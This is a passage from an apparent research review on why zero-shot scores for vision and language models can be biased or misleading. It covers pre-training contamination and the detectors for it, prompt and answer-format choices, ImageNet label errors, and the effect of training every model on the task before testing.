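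The two studies are compatible, because CLIP's accuracy can depend on concept frequency in the pre-training data even if other models' accuracy depends on it more. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that CLIP's results are not "zero-shot" in the older sense of recognising unseen categories. The results are still zero-shot in the sense of transfer to an unseen dataset. However, the scores don't carry over to rarer concepts, so a benchmark built around common ones will overstate how well a model recognises things in general.

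### Misleading backgrounds

Web data also contain misleading patterns of the kind that fine-tuned models pick up from benchmarks. The invented example of cows and camels included a zero-shot model that had learned during pre-training to rely on the background. Real CLIP models do this to some extent. *Waterbirds* is a test set that places birds on land or water backgrounds, and *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports these results for OpenAI's CLIP:

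| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

The model scored 18 points lower on waterbirds and 9 points lower on landbirds when only the background changed. It had not been trained on the Waterbirds dataset, so it must have learned the association between birds and backgrounds elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal in 2024 to look for the same weakness in unedited photographs. According to *SwordBench* (2026), the dataset divides animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, into those with common backgrounds and those with uncommon ones. CLIP models did reasonably well on the photographs with common backgrounds and significantly worse on the others. Wang and colleagues concluded that CLIP relies partly on the background.

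Later work casts doubt on how much of that drop comes from backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) repeated the test with a method that isolates the animal from its surroundings. For some models, gaps of about 10% and 6% hardly changed, so the background can't be the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examined which parts of each image influenced CLIP's answer and attributed the errors mainly to unusual viewpoints, differences in how large the animal appears, and confusion between similar species. An animal photographed in an unusual place may also be further away or seen from an odd angle. Waterbirds avoids this problem by changing only the background, so it provides better evidence that CLIP inherited the background cue.

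CLIP may still be less prone to such cues than trained classifiers. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers to misleading visual patterns, including 50 known quirks of ImageNet, but much worse at handling ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and images that contained written words. So zero-shot testing reduced the bias from a benchmark's visual quirks but added errors from the use of class names.

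### Practice at the same task

Pre-training can expose a language model to a whole task, since the web is full of worked examples, exam questions and copies of research datasets. In *Task Contamination* (2023), Li and Flanigan used release dates to look for signs of this. They tested 12 models on 16 datasets. In 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs, the dataset was released before the model's training data was collected, so the model could have seen it. In the other 56, the dataset was newer.

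The researchers compared models with a baseline that always gives the most common label. In both zero-shot and few-shot tests, models were far more likely to beat this baseline by a statistically significant margin on the older datasets. On newer datasets for which the researchers could not get a model to reproduce training examples, models rarely beat it by such a margin.

Li and Flanigan caution that datasets may have become harder over the years, which would produce the same pattern without any contamination. They also note that some "new" datasets may have leaked anyway, for instance if their makers reused older material, which would hide part of the effect. In the pooled count, some of the difference between older and newer datasets could also come from differences between models, because a more recent model has more datasets released before its cut-off date and is usually a better model.

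The models date from 2023 or earlier, so their failures on new tasks are weak evidence about the language models of late 2026. The method is still useful because release dates are public even when training data is secret. But it can only show that a model could have trained on a task, not how much it did, and models may differ in that too.

### Detectors and false alarms

When developers keep their training data secret, auditors have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. A model that has memorised a test might continue the test's questions word for word, assign them unusually high probabilities, or do much worse when someone rephrases them. None of these signs is conclusive, because an easy or widely quoted question can produce the same behaviour.

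*Uncovering the Tells* (2026) compared eight detectors on text datasets that 11 language models were known to have seen or not seen. It set each detector's threshold so that about 5% of unseen datasets would trigger a false alarm. The table shows three of the detectors, including the paper's own, LCS.

| Detector | What it needs from the model | False alarms on unseen datasets | Seen datasets detected |
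|---|---|---|---|
| LCS | Text output only | 5.0% | 89.9% |
| CoDeC | Word probabilities | 5.0% | 85.3% |
| Min-K% | Word probabilities | 5.6% | 12.4% |

Of the detectors that needed only text output, only LCS found more than 39.5% of the seen datasets. Six of its nine false alarms came from a single collection of 2025 patents. Patents are full of standard phrases, which may lead LCS to flag new ones as seen.

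At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of flags that are false depends on how common contamination is. If an auditor checks 1,000 model-dataset pairs and 100 are contaminated, LCS would correctly flag about 90 and wrongly flag about 45, so one flag in three would be false. Min-K% would correctly flag about 12 and wrongly flag about 50.

Comparing a model with an uncontaminated version of itself reduces false alarms about test questions in its training data. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) measured how much accuracy fell when test questions were paraphrased, then subtracted the fall for an uncontaminated base model. It detected 62% to 86% of the deliberately contaminated models. Without the subtraction, it would have reported widespread contamination on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, even where there was none. Outside auditors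 seldom have an uncontaminated version of a commercial model to compare it with.

The two control models in that experiment had trained on the benchmark's training split but not its test questions, and the method flagged neither. This was correct for a detector of leaked test questions. But the LAION experiment with ImageNet's training split shows that training-split data can also inflate a score, so a model can pass this kind of audit and still have the bias that zero-shot evaluation should prevent.

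*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) shows how much controls matter. It audited four open models on three sets of questions about medical images that had been public for years. An image detector searched 1.85 million figures from medical papers for close matches to the test images, with a threshold meant to give a 1% false alarm rate. The detector flagged none of 2,000 paintings. On VQA-RAD, whose images come from a different source, it flagged 0.9% with one image encoder and 4.9% with another.

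On the SLAKE-En benchmark, the same two encoders flagged 4.2% and 19.8% of the images. Xu and colleagues inspected all 20 flagged images and found at most one true copy. The other 19 had been matched to scans of different patients that showed the same body part from the same angle. The models did not consistently give the correct answers higher probability on flagged images than on others.

Another detector uses the order of the questions. A model that trained on a benchmark's file may assign the questions a higher probability in their published order than in random orders. Two of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark gave a positive result. One was on a pathology benchmark, where BLIP-2, a general-purpose model from 2023 with no known training on medical benchmarks, also gave a positive result. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the published order, which seems to group questions by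 source. The other positive result, for Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE-En, passed every check. On a fourth dataset, OmniMedVQA, all five models tested gave positive results and BLIP-2 did not, but the public copy contains only a training split, which developers may have used openly.

The audit's last two detectors flagged questions that were unusually easy for one model compared with others, and pairs of models for which the same questions were easy. The results initially suggested heavy contamination, and two models had identical lists of the 25 easiest questions on SLAKE-En. Xu and colleagues then added BLIP-2, which triggered both detectors in the same way. They now advise against using either detector without an outside control.

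Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, trained two open vision-language models on the test questions of two benchmarks, so they knew which models were contaminated. Existing detectors missed some of these models or gave inconsistent signals. One detector checks whether a model has become better at answering without the image. After three passes through the test questions, one model had become worse at this, so the detector missed the contamination.

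Their own method uses an image generator to change the picture so that a different answer is correct, for example by altering the number on a speed-limit sign. A clean Qwen2-VL model scored 62.0% on the original questions and 78.2% on the altered ones, which were somewhat easier. After three passes of training on the test questions, it scored 99.0% on the originals and 56.0% on the altered versions. The method identified every contaminated model in the comparison and flagged none of the clean ones.

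That is a much easier case than a web crawl, however, because these models were trained on the test questions at the end of their training, most of them several times. A single copy among hundreds of millions of images would be harder to detect. Park and colleagues did not test for that because repeating the pre-training would have cost too much.

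## Studies that vary prompts, labels and scoring

Even when a model's pre-training data contain nothing from a benchmark, its zero-shot score depends on how the evaluator words the class names, what form the evaluator allows answers to take, and which answers the benchmark's annotators marked as right. A fine-tuned model can adapt to these choices by training on the dataset's own examples, but a zero-shot model can't, so its score reflects the choices as well as the model. Evaluators can also tune the wording and answer format to the benchmark, which brings back some of the bias that zero-shot evaluation should avoid.

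### Class names and templates

A class name on its own can be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and a text encoder given only the word "crane" produces the same embedding for both. In a pet dataset, "boxer" means a dog, but without context it could also mean an athlete. Radford and colleagues therefore added context to CLIP's templates, such as "a type of pet" for pets and "a satellite photo of" for satellite images.

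Templates also help because the captions in CLIP's pre-training data are usually phrases or sentences rather than single words. On ImageNet, using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class names raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Averaging the embeddings from 80 templates, including "a photo of a big {label}" and "a photo of a small {label}", added another 3.5 points. Across 36 datasets, better wording raised accuracy by almost five points on average, about as much as using four times as much computation.

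Much of this is legitimate. Anyone who needs to sort satellite images knows what they are and can say so in the prompt. Trying many templates on labelled images and keeping the best ones is different, because the labels then help to choose the classifier.

Some class names are wrong. Kisel and colleagues report that almost all the pictures in ImageNet's "black-footed ferret" class, which is named after an endangered wild species, show domestic ferrets. A model trained on ImageNet learns what the class contains, so the misleading name doesn't lower its score, but a zero-shot model that can tell the two animals apart loses points for doing so. Šuppa and Kopčan found the same problem with the names of hate-speech labels.

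Language models are sensitive to the whole wording of a question, not only to the class names. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* that this makes it hard to tell whether a poor result comes from the prompt or the model. They tested their models on two collections of tasks. The first has one prompt per task, so a bad prompt can't be distinguished from a bad model. For the second, they averaged results over many prompts and reported the spread, which at least shows how much the wording matters.

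### Tuning without training

Radford and colleagues acknowledged that they repeatedly checked CLIP's performance on full validation sets while developing it. These sets often contain thousands of labelled examples, which nobody facing a new task would have. The researchers also described their suite of 27 datasets as co-adapted with CLIP, meaning that the choice of datasets and the model's development had influenced each other. CLIP's scores therefore fail two of the conditions for an unbiased zero-shot score.

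Nobody has measured how much this raised CLIP's scores, but there are figures for a similar practice with language models. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, tested small language models at 11 stages of training, usually with several prompts per task. At the first stage, when the models had learned very little, accuracy with the best prompt was already 3.0 points higher than the average over all prompts. By the end of training, the difference was 5.3 points. Some prompts may really be better than others, but part of the best prompt's advantage is luck and would disappear on new examples.

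Information about a dataset can also enter a zero-shot evaluation through descriptions of its classes. In *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Zhang and Thomas (2025) present a method in which a model matches each image to a written description of a class, covering features such as a bird's beak and plumage. They say the method requires no training samples. Earlier researchers had taken such descriptions from language models or the web. Atabuzzaman and colleagues instead gave a vision-language model ten pictures of each class, had it describe each picture, and had a language model merge the ten descriptions.

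They kept those pictures out of the test, but choosing ten pictures of every class still requires labels, so the method isn't zero-shot, for the same reason that a nearest-neighbour test isn't. For the 200 bird species in one of their datasets, it needs 2,000 labelled images. The new descriptions raised a small open model's accuracy on the food dataset Food-101 from 50.7% to 63.8%. When the descriptions included the class names, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 67.1%. On a dataset of cars, the new descriptions made almost no difference. Some of the improvement may come from using a better model to write the descriptions.

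Under a stricter protocol, evaluators would see no labelled examples from the benchmark until they had fixed the saved version of the model, the class names and templates, the answer format, the rule for turning answers into classes, and the list of datasets. They could tune these choices on other datasets. They could also write several prompts in advance and report the average and spread of the scores instead of the best result. Radford and colleagues suggested creating new benchmarks specifically for zero-shot transfer, because most existing ones were built for supervised training. A strict protocol would probably lower zero-shot scores, since evaluators could not reword a bad prompt after seeing the results.

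### The form of the answer

CLIP always picks one of the classes it is given, but multimodal language models answer in words, so the evaluator must decide which words to allow and how to interpret them. Kisel and colleagues compared the three formats described earlier: choosing from all 1,000 class names (closed-world), choosing from four names (multiple-choice), and naming the object freely (open-world).

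In the closed-world format, models sometimes gave a name that was not on the list, despite clear instructions. InternVL3.5 did this on 0.9% of images, GPT-4o on 5.3%, Qwen3-VL on 10.5% and LLaVA-OneVision on 26.8%. Some earlier studies had counted all such answers as wrong. Kisel and colleagues used a text encoder to replace each one with the class name whose embedding was closest. About 44% of LLaVA-OneVision's off-list answers were correct after this step. The open-world format uses the same procedure for every answer. The table shows accuracy under ImageNet's original labels.

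| Model | Closed-world, stray answers wrong | Closed-world, stray answers mapped | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |

LLaVA-OneVision is 21 points behind InternVL3.5 in the first column and almost 3 points ahead in the last. Even within one format, changing the text encoder and adding templates to the class names raised Qwen3-VL's open-world accuracy from 57.7% to 68.7%, although the model's answers were the same.

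Multiple-choice scores depend on the wrong options, called distractors. Kisel and colleagues tested this on one image from each of 625 classes. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Wrong options | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three random classes | 99.6% |
| Three classes with similar names | 95.9% |
| Three classes that the ImageNet-trained model EVA-02 often confuses with the right one | 90.7% |
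| All 999 other classes | 74.7% |

They report that accuracy drops by 10 to 15 points when the hardest distractors replace random ones. Among the four models in the table of formats, the drop ranged from 9 points for GPT-4o to 19 for LLaVA-OneVision. With random distractors, a model hardly needs to recognise the object, because the other three options are usually absurd. It can also get credit for picking a mistaken official label because the alternatives are even worse. When Kisel and colleagues scored GPT-4o's answers in the easiest version against corrected labels, its accuracy fell from 99.6% to 91.0%.

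The order of the images can matter as much as the distractors. Evaluators often send several images in one request to save money. Kisel and colleagues sent ten at a time and found that when all ten came from the same class, models tended to give them all the same label. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 75.8% to 86.0% and Qwen3-VL's from 63.5% to 77.0%. Evaluators who send images class by class could therefore inflate accuracy by ten points without noticing.

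The number of options presented at once also affects models differently. Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, on the 200 bird species by giving it five descriptions at a time and carrying its choice into the next round. It scored 53.0% this way, but only 15.2% when given all 200 descriptions together. GPT-4o, a larger model, scored 70.5% with all 200 together.

These effects are often larger than the differences between models. A badly chosen format can make a zero-shot model look much worse than it is, while easy distractors and sorted images make it look better. Choosing a format by its results is also a form of tuning. Kisel and colleagues report each multimodal model's score with the format that did best on the test images, so GPT-4o's 76.4% is slightly inflated.

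### Relabelling ImageNet

Each ImageNet picture has a single label, usually the search term used to find it. Kisel and colleagues asked trained annotators to relabel all 31,250 test images from 625 classes, with as many labels per image as necessary. They left out most wild animals, which non-experts can't reliably identify. The annotators found objects from more than one class in 38% of the images, and no object from any ImageNet class in 4%. On another 2,972 images, they replaced the original label with one or more others, including 1,894 images that got exactly one new label.

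Under the new labels, an answer counts as correct if it matches any of an image's labels or if the image has no valid label. Both rules make scoring more lenient for every model, so a higher score means little by itself. Comparing how much different models gained is more useful.

| Model | Use of ImageNet's training labels | Original labels | New labels | 1,894 images with one corrected label | Rejected labels repeated |
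|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Trained on them | 90.1% | 90.0% | 26.8% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Trained on them | 88.2% | 88.9% | 27.2% | 58% |
| DINOv3, nearest-neighbour | Looks them up | 84.2% | 85.6% | 27.1% | 54% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | Zero-shot | 84.1% | 87.1% | 33.9% | 48% |
| DINOv3, with text encoder | Zero-shot | 81.0% | 85.0% | 36.0% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | Zero-shot | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38.3% | 38% |
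| InternVL3.5 | Zero-shot | 64.3% | 72.6% | 39.0% | 29% |

EVA-02 moved from 90.13% to 90.04%, while GPT-4o moved from 76.40% to 82.36%. EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7.

The last column is calculated from the share of images that each model got right under both sets of labels. A model loses credit for an image only when it gives the original label and the annotators rejected that label. EVA-02 lost credit for about 1,800 images, 61% of the 2,972 with a rejected label, but gained credit for about 1,770 others, so its score barely changed. GPT-4o lost credit for about 1,130 images and gained it for about 2,990.

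We would expect this if trained models learn a dataset's labelling errors. Many of the same errors appear in ImageNet's training and test splits, so a model that learns in training to call a domestic ferret a black-footed ferret will be marked right for it on the test split.

Differences in general ability can't explain the pattern. On single-label images where the annotators kept the original label, EVA-02 scored 96.4% and InternVL3.5 71.1%. But on those where they replaced it, EVA-02 scored 12 points lower than InternVL3.5. EfficientNet-L2, whose developers trained it to tolerate label errors, did no better than EVA-02.

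The two DINOv3 rows use encoders from the same family, neither of them fine-tuned on ImageNet. The nearest-neighbour version takes its answers from ImageNet's labelled training images. It did 9 points worse on the corrected images than the version that uses class names, despite having a much larger encoder. Using the labels seems to be enough to pass on the errors, without any change to the model's weights.

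### Can the new labels be trusted?

The annotators saw a model's 20 most likely classes for each image, which may have biased the new labels towards classes that models tend to predict. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), which extends the project to all of ImageNet's test images, took these suggestions from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. If the earlier round did the same, the suggestions should have favoured CLIP-style models such as SigLIP 2. But the multimodal language models, which tend to make different mistakes from CLIP-style models, did better on the corrected images. The suggestions may have influenced the results, but are unlikely to explain them fully.

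The annotators' own mistakes are a bigger concern. Kisel and colleagues asked them to recheck the corrected images on which GPT-4o disagreed with them, showing the competing labels without saying where each came from. For images with one corrected label, the annotators decided that about half of the disputed corrections were completely wrong, which is around 500 of the 1,894 corrections. GPT-4o's answer was among the options, which may have helped it. The exact scores on the corrected images are therefore unreliable, and some models lost points for right answers.

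A small test with expert labels gives some reassurance. In an earlier project, a specialist had relabelled images from four classes of the weasel family. On 159 of these images, EVA-02 scored 73.6% under the original labels and 80.5% under the expert's. The largest SigLIP 2 model went from 67.9% to 91.8%, and GPT-4o from 64.2% to 84.3%, so both zero-shot models overtook EVA-02 under the expert's labels. Four classes are not much evidence about the other 996, but SigLIP 2's lead of 11 points is too large to be chance.

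### The full test set and newer models

Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class. They excluded these images from their accuracy figures, which removes the unearned credit that such images gave in the earlier comparison. They also tested newer multimodal models.

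| Model | Original labels | New labels | 2,763 images with one corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |
| SigLIP 2, largest, zero-shot | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4, zero-shot | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 4, zero-shot | 69.5% | 74.9% | 45.9% |

The results follow the same pattern as before. GPT-5.4 scored lower here than GPT-4o did in the earlier study, but the scores aren't comparable because GPT-5.4 also had to identify the difficult animals and answer in the open-world format. The annotators have begun checking their labels against multimodal models' answers, so the newer labels may favour such models slightly more than the earlier ones did.

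No set of labels is entirely neutral, because annotators have to decide how closely to look. Earlier relabelling projects found several classes in 11% to 22% of ImageNet's test images, while Volkov and colleagues found them in 33%. They first asked annotators to label every visible object, but the results depended on how far each annotator zoomed in, so they settled on objects that stand out immediately.

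Accepting any of several labels is also more lenient than ordinary scoring. For a stricter test, the researchers cropped 38,628 sections of images, each containing exactly one labelled object. EVA-02 had led the largest SigLIP 2 model by 2.4 points on whole images, but it trailed by 1.1 points on the crops (77.8% against 78.9%). This reversal may be partly because EVA-02 was trained on whole ImageNet photographs, with their typical framing, and not only because of the labels.

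Label errors probably affect the shifted test sets too. Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer. That answer differed from the corrected labels on 4.7% of such images in ImageNet, and from the official labels on 11.2% in ImageNetV2 and 13.4% in ImageNet-Sketch. They attribute the excess over ImageNet's rate to wrong labels, which implies at least 436 errors among ImageNetV2's 10,000 images. This assumes that the two models are as reliable on the shifted test sets as on ImageNet. The assumption is doubtful for sketches, because every model they tested did worse on drawings and toys. It is more reasonable for ImageNetV2, whose makers copied ImageNet's procedure.

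If ImageNetV2 inherited ImageNet's labelling habits, a model trained on ImageNet will get credit for the same mistakes on both datasets. This may be one reason CLIP's linear probe improved on ImageNetV2 while getting worse on most other shifted sets. The drop in accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 could then also understate how much a fine-tuned model depends on ImageNet's errors.

The relabelling supports the claim that a model can raise its fine-tuned score by learning a dataset's quirks, but it also shows that zero-shot scores can be too low. If the new labels are roughly right, the original ones understate GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 5 points but give nearly the right figure for EVA-02. Averaging over more datasets would not correct this, because most datasets contain some wrong or missing labels, and a zero-shot model cannot learn which ones.

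### Choosing a setup without knowing the right answer

High scores may only mean that a test is easy, so Qian and colleagues looked for a better way to choose an evaluation setup than taking the one with the highest scores. They studied base language models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Developers often train small base models on several candidate datasets, then train a large model on the dataset that produced the best scores.

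The evaluation setup can change which training dataset ranks first. Qian and colleagues tested six Norwegian models in two reasonable ways and got largely opposite rankings. Of the 15 pairs of models, 12 changed order (Kendall's τ = −0.6). The model trained on MADLAD-400, a web collection, came first in one ranking and last in the other.

Without knowing the true ranking, they judged each setup by three criteria:

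| Criterion | How they calculated it |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | The rank correlation between a model's amount of training and its score, averaged over models |
| Non-randomness | The best final score minus the score from guessing, divided by the typical variation between a model's last five saved versions |
| Ranking consistency | The agreement between the rankings of the models at neighbouring points in training |

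For instance, if the best model scores 45% where guessing gives 25%, and scores typically vary by 2 points late in training, non-randomness is 10. A setup does well if scores rise with training and are well above chance, and if the ranking of the models stays stable.

Qian and colleagues applied these criteria to 26 models with two billion weights each, using 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. They compared setups that differed in only one choice and counted how often each option did better. Using several prompts was better than using one. Measuring the probability that a model gave to the correct answer did better in 93% of its comparisons, and plain accuracy in 6%. Accuracy changes only when the correct answer overtakes all the others, so it misses gradual progress. They also recommend dividing the logarithm of each answer's probability by its number of characters, since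 longer answers are otherwise at a disadvantage.

For small models, scoring the full text of each answer worked better than listing the answers and asking for a letter. Small models probably haven't yet learned how lettered questions work, so they can get a question wrong even if they have learned the answer. The advantage was smaller in three larger models, with seven to nine billion weights. Plain accuracy also became more useful, winning 37% of its comparisons. The best setup therefore depends on the model, which makes it harder to compare small and large models on the same test.

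Prompts with five solved examples did better than prompts with none in 70% of comparisons. The examples show the model what the task is, which reduces the effect of an unclear prompt. But they come from the dataset, so they can reveal some of its labelling conventions. Five examples can't reveal many, so an evaluator might reasonably accept that small risk for a steadier score.

Qian and colleagues caution that a setup can do well on all three criteria and still measure only a narrow skill. The criteria also can't detect bias. If models gradually learned during pre-training to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, a test full of that cue could produce scores that rise steadily, are well above chance and keep the models in a stable order.

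## Studies that train every model on the task before testing

Some researchers argue that zero-shot evaluation can itself be biased. Language models have had different amounts of exposure to a test's format, so their zero-shot scores reflect that exposure as well as the ability the test is meant to measure. To correct for this, these researchers give every model the same training on the task before testing it.

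These studies focus on task familiarity, which is how much earlier training has accustomed a model to the form of a test, apart from the ability being tested. This differs from contamination with test examples, because a model's training data can include multiple-choice questions without including the ones in the test.

A made-up example shows what equal training corrects. Two models have each learned enough to answer 70% of a benchmark's four-option questions. Model A has trained on many questions in this format. Model B handles the format on only 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, so it scores 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 25%, or 52%. The evaluators then train both models on the benchmark's training split. Both learn the format, as well as some patterns that hold only in that benchmark and add 5 points to each score.

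| Model | Direct test | After equal training | Other datasets, in a familiar format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| B | 52% | 75% | 70% |

The direct test shows an 18-point difference between two models with equal underlying ability. Training both models equally on the task removes the difference but leaves both scores 5 points too high. The trained scores are better for comparing the models, but the direct score is a better estimate of how accurate model A will be elsewhere.

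### Older and newer language models

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) provides the main evidence that familiarity distorts real comparisons. The researchers tested 56 base language models, with 70 million to 70 billion weights, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to report practices that prepare a model for benchmarks. Qwen's developers added examples of instructions to the pre-training data, StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to resemble question answering, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 used benchmark results to choose their mix of data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider these practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

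The two benchmarks were MMLU, which has four-option questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. Neither is classification in the sense used here, because MMLU's options change with every question and GSM8K's answers are numbers. The direct tests weren't strictly zero-shot either, since each prompt included five solved examples.

Newer models often have more pre-training behind them, so the researchers had to separate that from any other advantage. They fitted the equation

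$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where *A* is accuracy, *C* is the amount of computation used in pre-training, *r* is the accuracy of guessing, and *c*<sub>e</sub> is the point below which models only guess. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same data and fitted the equation again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. As a check, they trained one copy of each older model on the task and compared the trained copies with the untrained ones.

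| Average lead, in points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, tested directly | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after training every model on the task | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with task training over older models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after training both groups on the task | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Older models trained on the task outperformed older models without that training by about as much as newer models did. Training every model on the task removed both leads. The pattern was much the same in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

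These results would also appear if the training taught mathematical ability. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches a model some mathematics as well as the format of the answers. If newer models had learned more mathematics in pre-training, the extra training could have let the older ones catch up, and the original 19-point lead would have partly reflected a real difference in ability.

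Another experiment avoids this problem because it changes only the test. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use a "cloze" format. The evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it the list of options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both as multiple-choice tests in MMLU's style.

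| Lead of newer models, in points | Cloze format | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after training every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The first two columns cover the same questions and models, so the newer models' lead of 11 or 12 points must come from the format. Memorised test answers would have helped in both formats. When the researchers made the opposite change to MMLU, from multiple choice to cloze, the newer models' lead almost disappeared. This is good evidence that newer models were better at multiple-choice questions without knowing more of the answers.

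Other evidence suggests that models learn formats separately. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model could first produce the same facts in different kinds of test. The model could complete sentences with them after 70,000 training steps and answer multiple-choice questions about them after 99,000, but it could judge whether statements were true only late in pre-training.

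Differences in familiarity with the task can change which family of models looks best. In direct tests on both benchmarks, Qwen 1.5 seemed clearly better than Llama 2, while the Pythia models did no better than guessing. After equal training on the task, all three families reached similar accuracy for the same amount of computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also estimate that direct tests exaggerated the progress of newer models, relative to computation, by a factor of about five or six.

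All of these models are now old, but familiarity with particular benchmarks still seems to affect scores. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of 89 coding tasks and 62.5% of modified versions. Some of that drop could be because the modified tasks were harder.

### Rankings across 24 benchmarks

If zero-shot tests partly measure familiarity with the task, they should rank models inconsistently across benchmarks, because a model may have been trained for one benchmark and not another. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, checked this with 61 models of up to 14 billion weights and 24 benchmarks. They tested each model zero-shot, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each benchmark's training split, using up to 50,000 examples, and tested that copy on the same benchmark, for a total of 1,464 fine-tuned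 models.

Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ over all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 in direct tests to 0.76 after training, and τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. If there are no ties, two rankings put a share (1 + τ)/2 of model pairs in the same order. On average, two benchmarks therefore ranked roughly 24% of model pairs in opposite orders in direct tests and 12% after training.

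Nine of the benchmarks are text classification tasks with the same few labels for every example. They include MNLI and SST-2, in which models classify film reviews as positive or negative. Agreement among these nine rose from 0.54 to 0.75, so the effect isn't limited to exam questions. Putting five solved examples in the prompt raised the overall average only to 0.61.

Much of the agreement comes from the wide range of model sizes, because large models beat small ones on almost everything once all have learned the format. Zhang and colleagues also calculated τ among models of similar size.

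| Weights, in billions | Direct test | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Training increases agreement between benchmarks in every group, but benchmarks still often rank similar models differently. Among models with 7 to 8 billion weights, two benchmarks order 36% of the pairs differently after training, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. A single benchmark therefore gives fairly little help in choosing between two models of this size, with or without training.

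The choice of benchmarks may also have affected the result a little. Zhang and colleagues dropped five because more than a fifth of the models, mostly small ones, did not improve with fine-tuning, and this probably favours their method. They dropped a sixth, PAWS-EN, because its direct ranking conflicted with those of nearly every other benchmark, which they attribute to an odd prompt, and leaving it out favours direct testing.

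Rankings can be consistent without being correct, since larger models may simply be better at learning whatever a training split contains, including its quirks. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how well the base models predicted new text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and scientific abstracts. The resulting rankings agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average τ of 0.78), so the fine-tuned rankings reflect something the models had already learned in pre-training. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51.

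A more direct check would be to fine-tune every model on one dataset and rank the models on another dataset for the same task. Zhang and colleagues tested each model only on the benchmark they had trained it on.

### Training on the test questions without their answers

Many benchmarks have no training split, so evaluators who train every model before testing must choose other training data, and their choice can strongly affect the results. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the training dataset.

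Choosing the training set most similar to the test may not solve this. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) found almost no correlation (0.11) between how similar in meaning a training set was to a test and how much training on that set helped.

The 16-point range is a serious problem for interpreting a single score. It matters less for comparing models that have all trained on the same data, if they benefit from it about equally. Wang and Heckel varied the data for only one model, so their experiment doesn't show whether the choice of data would change a ranking.

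Their alternative trains each model on the benchmark's own questions, in two stages:

1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer. Reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to make correct answers more likely, which mainly teaches it the format.
2. The model answers the benchmark's questions without seeing the correct answers. It produces 32 answers to each question, and the training rewards those that match the most common one.

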